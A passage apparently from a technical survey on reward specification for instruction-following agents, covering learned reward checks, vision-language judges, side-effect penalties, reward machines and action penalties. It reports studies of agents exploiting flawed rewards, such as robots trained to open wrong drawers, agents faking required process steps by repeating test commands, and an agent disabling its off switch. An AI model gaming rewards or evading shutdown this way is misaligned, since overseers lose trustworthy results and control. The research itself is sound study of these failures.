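Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate the need for learned checks with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere in the grid, in any orientation, with stray blue blocks anywhere around it. Even a two-by-two square of blocks has 14,364,000 valid end states in their five-by-five grid. The square fits in 16 places and comes in 3 colours, the agent can stand on any of 25 tiles, and four distracting blocks in one of the other two colours can occupy the remaining 21 tiles in 5,985 ways. A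 short rule about neighbouring tiles covers all these states, but somebody would have to write such a rule for every shape word, and for unrestricted English the rules would amount to a full interpreter of the language.

### How AGILE learns a check

AGILE stands for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. It trains two neural networks at once: the agent's policy, and a *discriminator* that supplies the reward. The discriminator receives an instruction c and a picture of a state s, and returns D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that s satisfies c. Training works like this:

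1. The designer supplies a fixed set of instructions, each with a picture of a state that satisfies it. These are the positive examples, and they contain no record of how anyone reached the state.
2. The agent attempts instructions, and the program stores the states it visits together with the instruction it was following. These are the negative examples.
3. The discriminator learns to give high scores to the positive examples and low scores to the negative ones.
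4. At every step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and learns from this reward in the usual way.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat throughout training. The discriminator adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's states + average of −log D(c, g) over the example goal states g

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the picture is an example, but about 2.30 if it comes from the agent. The method is adversarial because the agent earns reward by reaching states that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the examples.

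Labelling all the agent's states as failures is reasonable at first, when nearly all of them are. But as the agent improves, more of the states labelled as failures are actually successes. Suppose a particular state makes up a share a of the examples for an instruction and a share b of the agent's stored states. The loss is then smallest when the state's score is D = a/(a + b). If a finished L in one corner makes up 2% of the examples and 0.1% of the agent's states, the ideal score is about 0.95 and the agent gets its reward. Once the agent builds that L often enough for it to make up 4% of its states, the ideal score drops to 0.33. The agent then stops getting the reward, although the L is as good as before, and its performance gets worse.

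Bahdanau and colleagues rank the agent's states by score and discard the highest-scoring ones, because these are the most likely to be real successes. They use only the lowest-scoring fraction, ρ, as negative examples for the discriminator. The best setting was ρ = 25%. With larger values, training started faster but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. Near misses also score highly, so they tend to be discarded too, although they are the negative examples from which the discriminator could learn most.

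### How well it worked

The first test used 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. This task also had a programmed check, so the researchers could compare that check with the learned one. AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9%, but it needed the extra task of predicting rewards to get there. Without that task, it learned more slowly than AGILE's agent.

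AGILE also did as well on a held-out 10% of instructions as on those it had trained on, so the discriminator had generalized beyond its training instructions. But the discriminator needed many examples. The agent reached roughly 60% success with 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, and the best results required more than 100,000.

The second test used the shape words, for which nobody wrote a check. People judged 200 final states and found the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but 24% of the time when four blocks of another colour were in the way. Most of these failures seem to come from trouble moving blocks around obstacles, since the agent tended towards the right shape and got stuck. AGILE needed no programmed check here, but the programmer still had to define each shape in the program that generated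 the 100,000 example pictures. Outside a simulation, people could label photographs instead.

A learned check can also remain useful when the environment changes and the policy it trained starts to fail. Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, which changed how instructions could be carried out but not what they meant. The policy's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Further training against the same discriminator, now frozen, raised it to 69.3%.

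### What a check picks up from its examples

Examples can reflect requirements that nobody thought to state. If the vase is intact in every example of "pick up a red object" but often broken in the states the agent reaches, the discriminator can learn to give states with a broken vase a low score. A programmed check would include this frame condition only if someone wrote it down.

However, the discriminator may learn regularities in the examples that are irrelevant to the task. If the agent is in the left half of the room in every example, the discriminator could learn to reject a correct pick-up on the right. It can also misidentify the goal, just as an agent can. For instance, if every example of "a red object" is a red ball, it may learn to accept any ball. The agent's own states may correct this, because a state in which it holds a blue ball enters the data as a failure. But if the discriminator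 already gives that state a high score, AGILE may discard it as a probable success.

AGILE has another limit that better examples cannot remove. Its discriminator receives one state at a time, so, like the final-state check, it cannot evaluate the path or penalize a walk through the sleeper's room.

### A judge that remembers the run

Checking some ordinary BabyAI instructions also requires information about earlier states. This was true of two of the four levels in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020). In PickupLoc, the instruction may be "pick up a box in front of you", and by the time the agent lifts a box, its view no longer shows where the box was at the start. In PutNextLocal, an agent told to put the green ball next to the red key could move the key instead and produce the same final arrangement. The robot that pushed the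 pot towards the can used the same ambiguity.

BabyAI's programmed verifier deals with the first problem by choosing its targets at the start of the episode. Żołna and colleagues gave their discriminator a memory, so it could process the whole run before scoring it, and rewarded the agent only at the end. Their positive examples were whole demonstrations, including the actions.

Memory did not fix the corrupted labels. The researchers call the agent's successful runs *false negatives* when they enter the discriminator's training data as failures. These are errors in the training labels, unlike false fails, which are wrong verdicts by the finished check. To measure the effect of false negatives, the researchers used BabyAI's true reward to remove every successful run from the negative examples, without letting the agent learn from that reward. This method isn't a practical fix, because anyone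 who had the true reward could train the agent on it directly.

The practical remedy changes the instruction instead of discarding the run. If the agent was told to go to the yellow key, the program pairs its run with another instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and labels the pair a failure. This is almost the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which looks for an instruction that a failed run did satisfy. The new label is usually correct, but a run that lifts a red key is also a success for "pick up a key". A second discriminator learns to distinguish complete demonstrations from unfinished ones, so that the agent cannot earn full reward for a run that suits the instruction only better than a random run would.

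The table shows success rates with an eighth of the demonstrations that plain copying needs to solve each level, or roughly 16,000, 44,000 and 31,000 demonstrations:

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 90.8% | 95.9% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial training, all agent runs labelled failures | 86.6% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| Same, with successful runs removed using the true reward | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
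| Changed instructions plus the second discriminator | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Labels therefore account for much of the difference between a mediocre learned check and a good one. But the results also depended on a rule requiring the agent to end the episode by declaring that it was done. Without this rule, the best method's success rate fell to 63.8%, 47.3% and 15.9%.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

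Both of these discriminators were trained from scratch and needed thousands of examples. A *vision-language model* has already learned from a large collection of pictures and text, so a designer can try it as a check without collecting any examples for the task.

One way to get a score is to turn the picture and the instruction into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and measure how closely they point in the same direction:

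score = (e_picture · e_text) / (‖e_picture‖ ‖e_text‖)

This is the *cosine similarity*, which is at most 1. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and subtracts a penalty for resembling the starting state. Scoring an image takes about 5 milliseconds. On pictures from successive stages of simulated robot tasks, the method's forward accuracy, which measures whether the score rises as the task advances, was 72%. All the pictures came from successful runs, so the test gives little evidence of how a convincing failure would score.

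Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether two instructions describe the same task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but lead to very different states. In their tests, scores stayed high when they reversed a run, negated its instruction, cut off part of the run or swapped the order of two tasks. With such a score, an agent told to get the red key can receive substantial credit for picking up the blue one.

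### Paying for a partial match

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so giving some credit for a partial match might help. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested this idea in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete long sequences of moves before earning anything. They used *language reward shaping*, which adds a reward whenever the agent's behaviour matches a sentence in a set of expert instructions.

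To separate the effect of partial credit from the errors of any particular model, they wrote a program that compared the agent's moves with target sequences. It followed one of three rules. The baseline agent had no language reward, only the game's own reward and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is the area under the learning curve, so it is higher for agents that start winning sooner and win more often:

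| Extra reward | Learning score | Training runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Half pay for partial matches, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Half pay for partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| A trained model instead of the program | 0.069 | 16.7% |

A full match always earned a higher reward than a partial one, so in theory the agents should have learned the right behaviour, but many did not. When order did not matter, the agent kept collecting the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. The researchers explain this with an analysis of one family of learning algorithms, in which the push towards acceptable behaviour is proportional to the difference between the rewards for acceptable and partly matching behaviour, so raising the reward for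 a partial match weakens the push.

Even perfect matching helped very little, and the difference between 0.608 and 0.550 is within the variation between training runs. Instructions can also steer an agent away from good solutions that the expert did not mention. For example, the baseline agent found that it could jump off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder. These results come from three rooms of one game. In the easiest room, the agents with a language reward learned faster than the baseline.

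### Why false passes do more harm

In follow-up work, Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. A false fail withholds a reward the agent deserved, which leaves it no worse off than it would be without the extra reward. A false pass gives the agent a reason to go somewhere useless and return there. In their analysis, false passes raise an upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while false fails leave it unchanged.

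They also damaged a perfect check on purpose. In one version they removed the reward from some of the states that deserved it, and in the other they added a small one-off reward of 0.1 to places that didn't. The added rewards hurt learning more. The comparison is not quite even, because a given percentage of the whole map covers many more places than the same percentage of the rewarding states. But false passes will also usually outnumber false fails in early training, because there are far more ways to fail than to succeed.

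Adding a learned reward made an agent perform worse on a BabyAI task that involved visiting a sequence of places. Its score fell from 24.9 with only the sparse programmed reward to 12.4 with one model and 19.4 with another, whereas adding a bonus for exploring instead raised it to 55.5. The models also failed to detect many real successes on this task, probably because BabyAI's simple shapes look very different from the pictures used to train them.

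The proposed remedy is to give the reward once, and only when the similarity exceeds a threshold based on the scores of known successes. This raised the two scores to 31.2 and 29.7. Reducing the reward for instructions that the model often marks as complete raised them further, to 37.5 and 33.6. Adding the exploration bonus brought the better agent to 57.7, barely more than the bonus achieved alone. The combination clearly beat the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge but did much worse than it in Crafter, a survival game. A stricter threshold therefore removes much of the damage, but whether the learned reward is worth adding depends on the task.

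When the learned check is the only source of reward, a designer cannot raise its threshold indefinitely, because an agent whose successes all fail the check has nothing to learn from.

### How often current models misjudge a run

Newer systems usually use a vision-language model to classify a video of the run as a success or a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 independently collected sources. It reports *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch.

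Suppose a check classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and an agent early in training succeeds in 5 of 100 runs. The check passes about 4 of the 5 successes and about 22 of the 95 failures. The agent would then learn mostly from failures, which make up around 85% of the rewarded runs.

All five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were based on, though two were only slightly lower. One of the five had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but almost 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced set, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

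When the evidence was unclear, errors seemed to lean towards judging the run a success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it often mentioned a doubt before the model passed the run anyway. In one case, the reasoning described an apple as being in a bowl it had never reached. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, so this is an impression, not a measured rate. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, in a repeat test.

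Other work has found similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt at opening a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a smaller model passed too many failed runs when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false passes.

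### What happens when an agent trains against the errors

These error rates come from runs that nobody optimized to fool the model. *SOLE-R1* tested the harder case, in which a model's estimate of progress was the only reward and the robots began with random actions. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached 50% success on 7 of 40 tasks. Many failures had high estimated progress but almost no real success. In a review of 100 runs, imagined success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures. For example, a gripper that hid an object from the camera could look as if it had lifted the object.

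SOLE-R1, a model trained for this job, reached 50% on 24 tasks, and only 9% of its failures came from wrongly detecting success. Part of the difference came from training it on real failures. Its developers also trained a version only on expert runs, some of them partly reversed, and robots exploited that version much more easily. SOLE-R1's own failures were more often false fails, where it missed a brief contact, for example, and gave the robot too little reward to learn from.

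A rising success rate does not rule out exploitation either. *CriticHack* found that training with a learned visual reward increased wrong-object failures along with success. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and Robometer supplied the reward. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and a wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9.

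Robometer scored a success higher than a run that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. It would still have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because most failures were runs in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise. Given one success and one failure at random, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time.

What matters for training is how an outcome scores compared with the runs it could replace. If the training method penalizes moving far from the original policy, and optimization is gentle, the frequency p of an outcome changes according to

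rate of change of log p = average reward for that outcome − average reward for all runs

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 overall. Wrong-drawer runs scored slightly lower than successes but still far above the overall average, so both outcomes became more common.

The comparison changes when the policy chooses between only two outcomes. In a stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a block, with a nearly identical red cube beside it. The untrained policy chose a cube by position, so whenever it stacked the wrong cube, it did so instead of stacking the right one. In one layout, Robometer gave the wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and the right ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that the mistake would become more common in this layout, and training raised it from 20% of runs to 69%. They predicted that it would not become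 more common in two other layouts, and there it disappeared.

Designers can use this as a test before training. They collect runs from the untrained policy, have a person or a simulator label the wrong-object failures, and compare the average score of those failures with that of the runs they compete with. The test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, though two of those predictions were made after training.

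The researchers also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. After each run, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score the new ones. On the untrained policy's runs, this lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, because the new pictures showed that drawer in its starting position. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own completion check. The method requires a simulator whose objects can be moved back and a program that identifies which objects the instruction names, but not a definition of success.

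## Adding conditions on side effects and on the path

Resetting every object that the instruction doesn't name removes the credit for opening the wrong drawer, but it also erases the evidence that the drawer was opened, so a robot that opened both drawers would score the same as one that opened only the right one. To discourage the extra change, a designer has to count it against the agent. Several remedies do this by adding conditions to the original check, either on what else may change or on how the agent reaches the result.

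### Comparing the whole state

The most direct way to test a frame condition is to compare everything before and after. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, do this for language-model agents that work in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, share trading and similar tasks. One nested table holds the state of all the apps. For each task, the researchers also store the state that a correct solution produces, and then they count:

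- T, the entries that a correct solution changes
- M, the entries among these that the agent set to the correct value
- B, the entries that should have stayed the same but didn't

An agent passes only if its completion rate, M/T, is 1 and its misbehaving rate, B/T, is 0.

Suppose we describe the red-object room with one entry for each object's location and one for the vase's condition. Lifting the red key should change only one entry, so T = 1. The direct route and the detour both score 1 on completion, but the direct route also scores 1 on misbehaving and fails, while the detour scores 0 and passes. The speed bonus can no longer make up for breaking the vase, because a run that breaks it earns no reward.

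But the comparison needs a complete target state, and "a red object" allows at least two, one with the key in the agent's hand and one with the ball. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each of their 47 tasks a single correct outcome. They also leave entries that don't matter, such as timestamps, out of the comparison. In the red-object room, the designer would have to leave out the agent's own position, and perhaps the position of any box that might block the way. If the designer leaves out box positions, the agent could carry the blue box to another corner unnecessarily and still pass.

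*E-Bench* (2026) reduces the work of writing target states. Language-model agents carry out the intended changes for its 323 tasks, and the recorded database differences become the grading standard. However, one recorded solution doesn't show which other outcomes the user would have accepted.

Comparing the initial and final states lets a reward check enforce frame conditions, but it fixes little else. The check still misses changes that the agent reverses before the end and actions that leave no trace, such as walking through the sleeper's room.

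### Listing the changes an agent may make

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks at every change the agent makes along the way. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set A of changes that the user has authorized, plus a little routine bookkeeping. If W is the set of changes the agent made, the unauthorized ones are

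D = W \ A

that is, everything in W that is not in A. For example, a request to answer a customer's email about an outage authorizes one reply. If the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment belongs to D.

Eleven models attempted every task. They met the goal conditions in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal conditions, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, but this figure overstates what a final-state check would miss. About three quarters of that 12.8% came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change counts as unauthorized. These tasks also have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal conditions included an unauthorized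 change.

A model's success rate was also a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

SABench checks each change individually, so it detects changes that the agent later reverses. It doesn't check actions that only read, so an agent could open a private message undetected while looking for the right one. As written, the formula also counts two identical replies as one, because W is a set. AppWorld's tests missed duplicate payment requests for much the same reason, until adding a count fixed the problem.

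The larger difficulty is that someone has to write A for every task, specifying which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users cannot do this exhaustively. Its method has the language model draft three to five constraints before it acts, such as "do not delete protected files", and then searches for a safe course of action. In simulated tool-use tasks, this lowered GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0%, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28. However, GPT-4 also judged which behaviour was unsafe, so a risk it failed to recognize could have been left out of both the constraints and the measured rate.

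### Penalizing side effects in general

A general side-effect penalty is an attempt to do without the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

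One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase, so an agent that has broken one loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* counts how much of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x, and R(s; x) describes how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot.

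Suppose every arrangement of the red-object room exists twice, once with the vase whole and once with it broken. The agent can reach every state before it breaks the vase, but only the half with a broken vase afterwards, so d = 0.5. If the penalty applies once, at the step when the vase breaks, the direct route has a value of 0.8875 − 0.5β. The detour still has a value of 0.83125, because the agent can undo everything it does on the way. Without discounting, the detour therefore has the higher value for any β above 0.1125, and the penalty protects the vase without anyone having to specify it.

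The protection weakens as the number of vases grows. Breaking a second vase removes half of the remaining states, which adds a penalty of only 0.25β, and breaking a third adds 0.125β. Suppose β = 0.2 and the agent can save four steps by breaking each of four vases. Breaking all four adds 0.1875 in penalties and 0.225 in speed bonus, so the agent does best to break them all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback, but this brings back part of the work that the general penalty was meant to avoid.

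*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies extra reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Then:

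penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Breaking a vase changes the reward the agent could get from every reward function that depends on whether the vase is whole. The penalty uses the absolute value of the change, so it also applies when the agent gains abilities. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value because an agent that disables its off switch gains abilities compared with one that lets itself be shut down.

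In small gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects. When it could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, the method avoided the side effect in all five test environments. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because the shutdown came too late for a one-step comparison to capture its effect fully.

### What to compare the state with

A penalty can cause harm of its own if it uses the wrong baseline. Both groups tested three:

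| Baseline | What the room would be like | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was at the beginning | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | As it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage, unless the comparison looks ahead |

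Krakovna and colleagues built an environment for each of the first two problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. In the other, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline treated an intact vase as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

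On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these two environments, so the badly chosen penalties caused most of the undesired behaviour. A penalty helped in a third environment, a box-pushing task like Sokoban. Without one, the agent pushed the box into a corner and scored 0. Relative reachability raised the score to nearly 1 with every baseline.

Stepwise inaction did well in all three environments, but it depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it adds no penalty.

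### When the task requires a side effect

Some tasks require damage, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and no general penalty can distinguish this from unwanted damage, such as breaking a vase. The agent will therefore complete such a task only if the reward exceeds the penalty for the damage required. Suppose the red key lies behind a paper seal that the agent must break, and breaking the seal halves the number of reachable states. With β = 2, the penalty of 1 exceeds the 0.8875 that the agent would earn, so it does best to leave the key alone.

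Attainable utility preservation has a similar limit. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing from the extra functions. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the goal was worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never went to it. BabyAI also ends the episode at the pick-up. Under the same assumptions, lifting the key on step 8 would be worth 0.8875 − λ, so the agent would have no reason to lift it if λ exceeded 0.8875.

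The designer therefore has to choose the weight well. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β for each environment by testing eight values against the hidden performance score. That is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but a designer who had such a score could train on it directly. Exact relative reachability also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the penalty's computed values with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight according to observed violations.

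These penalties help enforce frame conditions, especially by discouraging irreversible damage that nobody thought to list. They help little in the sleeper example, because an agent that enters the side room can usually leave and still reach every state it could reach before.

### Conditions on the run

In the sleeper example, the reward needs some memory of the route. A *reward machine* provides this by moving between states when certain events occur. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, some final states, a rule for moving between states and a rule for the reward. A separate *labelling function* takes the environment's state before an action, the action and the environment's state after it, and returns the events that have occurred.

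Here is a machine for "pick up the red object without opening the blue door":

```
events:
    r = the agent has just lifted a matching red object
    b = the agent has just opened the blue door

in state u0 (start):
    if b:        pay 0 and end the episode
    if r:        pay 1 and end the episode
    otherwise:   pay 0 and stay in u0
```

A final-state condition such as "carrying something red, and the blue door is closed" would pay an agent that opened the door, went through and shut it again. The machine wouldn't. In linear temporal logic, the same requirement is

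¬b U r

which means that r eventually happens and b does not happen before it. Programs can translate some specifications of this kind into reward machines.

A reward machine with more states can enforce more conditions. If the agent must open the blue door before picking up the red key, the machine moves from u0 to u1 when the door opens, and gives reward for the key only in u1. If the agent must hold the key for ten steps, the episode continues after the pick-up while the machine counts through ten states, and the count restarts if the agent drops the key. Reward machines can therefore restore path constraints, order and persistence, which a final-state check loses. As with the flag for the sleeper's room, the agent's policy needs access to the machine's current state.

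A finite machine cannot count without limit, but this hardly matters in an episode of 64 steps. Defining the events is a more practical difficulty. If the programmer defines b as "the blue door is open", an episode that starts with the door open fails at once, whatever the agent does. The machine specifies the order of r and b exactly, but the labelling function still has to define "lift" and "open".

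Language models can now write both parts. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of each task, had a second model criticize the draft, and let a person correct it if necessary. The machines also rewarded intermediate steps such as collecting a key. On three difficult MiniGrid tasks, agents trained with them came close to the maximum reward, while the comparison agents learned nothing. This is good evidence that the machines make learning easier, but weaker evidence that they capture unstated requirements, since a machine written from a sentence that doesn't mention the sleeper may well omit the sleeper too.

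Another approach states the condition in a sentence of its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, added lava, water and grass to a BabyAI grid and asked online workers to write 984 constraints. Some set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance or depend on earlier events, such as not stepping on water after grass. One part of the agent translates the sentence into a map of forbidden tiles and a limit h, and another part chooses actions so as to

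maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ h

A limit avoids having to choose a penalty large enough for every detour. Yang and colleagues add that very large penalties can destabilize training and produce an agent that does not move. Their agent earned up to 11 times the reward of earlier methods and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations on sentences it had not seen in training. But the sentences covered only three kinds of constraint, and the researchers had already programmed a cost for each. The limit also applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can still exceed it.

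### Penalizing single actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds penalties for particular bad actions to an ordinary outcome reward. The intended agents make phone calls for people, and calling outside business hours can help settle a dispute but still be unacceptable. Li and Shi argue that a program can often detect a bad action easily, even when it cannot detect whether the agent is making progress.

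Their method has two reward channels. The first rewards the outcome, as before. The second applies a fixed set of rules to each action and the state just before it. A violation, such as a destructive command, subtracts λ. Meeting an obligation, such as completing a required check, adds a credit whose size the designer sets. The training algorithm assigns these penalties and credits to the responsible action and normalizes the two channels separately so that neither dominates the other.

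The second channel also gives GRPO something to learn from when the outcome doesn't. If O is the outcome reward and Φ is the path score with weight w, the variance within a group of runs is

Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w² Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ)

When every run succeeds or every run fails, only the middle term remains. Suppose the agent lifts the red key in all eight runs but passes through the sleeper's room in three of them. The outcome rewards are equal, so they provide no training signal. With a penalty of 1 for entering the room, the average path score is −0.375. The three runs through the room score 0.625 below that average and the other five score 0.375 above it, so training makes the agent more likely to take the corridor.

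Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode, and the second channel brought violations close to zero without lowering success much. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on TerminalBench, where an agent types real shell commands and a rule can flag one that deletes files or a database. The averages over five training runs were:

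| | Outcome and path penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The difference in success is within the variation between runs, but violations fell almost sixfold, and not because the agent did less. Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so we can't tell from this experiment how the penalty would affect an agent that usually succeeds and sometimes needs a risky command to do so. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation, and also that they wrote the rules by hand.

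They draw four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalize a specific action that a program can recognize, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the acceptable alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries that alternative, and that it cannot fake it.

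The second rule comes from an experiment in theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each faulty proof step and no other reward. In all three training runs, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero, because it could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in one run out of three. In the red-object room, a penalty for entering the sleeper's room would have the same effect on its own, since an agent that never moves never enters that room.

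The task for the fourth rule required the agent to read an access file and request permission before editing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the edit silently failed. No reward helped, because the agent never tried the required steps and so never earned credit for them. After one demonstration, it solved new versions of the task perfectly.

Action penalties can enforce path constraints that someone can state as a rule, and they can cover frame conditions when one recognizable action does the damage. They don't specify what the person wants. In simulated airline customer service, penalties based on general rules, such as confirming before acting, led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this problem but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone. The rules could identify changes that the policy forbids, but the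 agent still had to work out which permitted change the customer wanted. Li and Shi point out that a rule identifying that change would amount to the task specification itself.

### Following the rules as a ritual

Conditions on the process can also reward an agent for only appearing to do the required work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train software agents with an outcome reward and a second reward for completing each stage of a plan, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a repair. Programs test some of the conditions for a stage, and a language model judges the rest. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can mislead the judge into passing the stage by running the same test command several times.

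To prevent this, Wang and colleagues penalize any step that matches one of six patterns, including running the same command three times in a row, printing fixed text and issuing commands that do nothing. The rules only subtract reward, so the agent cannot earn any by gaming them.

When the researchers repeated a short training experiment without these penalties, the trained model repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. With the penalties, it repeated almost none. The model trained without penalties also did worse on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a success rate of 49.4% compared with 56.0% for the model trained with them. The comparison seems to rest on one training run of each kind.

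An agent can take more useful steps without succeeding more often. Li and Shi used their second channel to train an agent on software bugs that were too hard for it. Tests per episode rose to 7.6 in one training run and 12.9 in another, partly because running tests earned a credit. The agent also learned some discipline, repeating failed commands less often though it earned no credit for this, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

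Penalizing one kind of pointless repetition can leave a similar kind unpenalized. Wang and colleagues penalize the third consecutive run of a command, and they separately penalize repeating a command within a stage when the environment has not changed. An agent could avoid both penalties by making a trivial edit between runs of the same test.

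## Treating the instruction as evidence of what was meant

A hand-written condition protects the vase only if somebody thinks to include it, and a general penalty on side effects can also discourage damage that the task requires. In another group of methods, the agent treats what the person wrote, said or did as evidence about the intended task, and acts on its estimate of that task rather than on a fixed goal condition.

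### The stated reward as an observation

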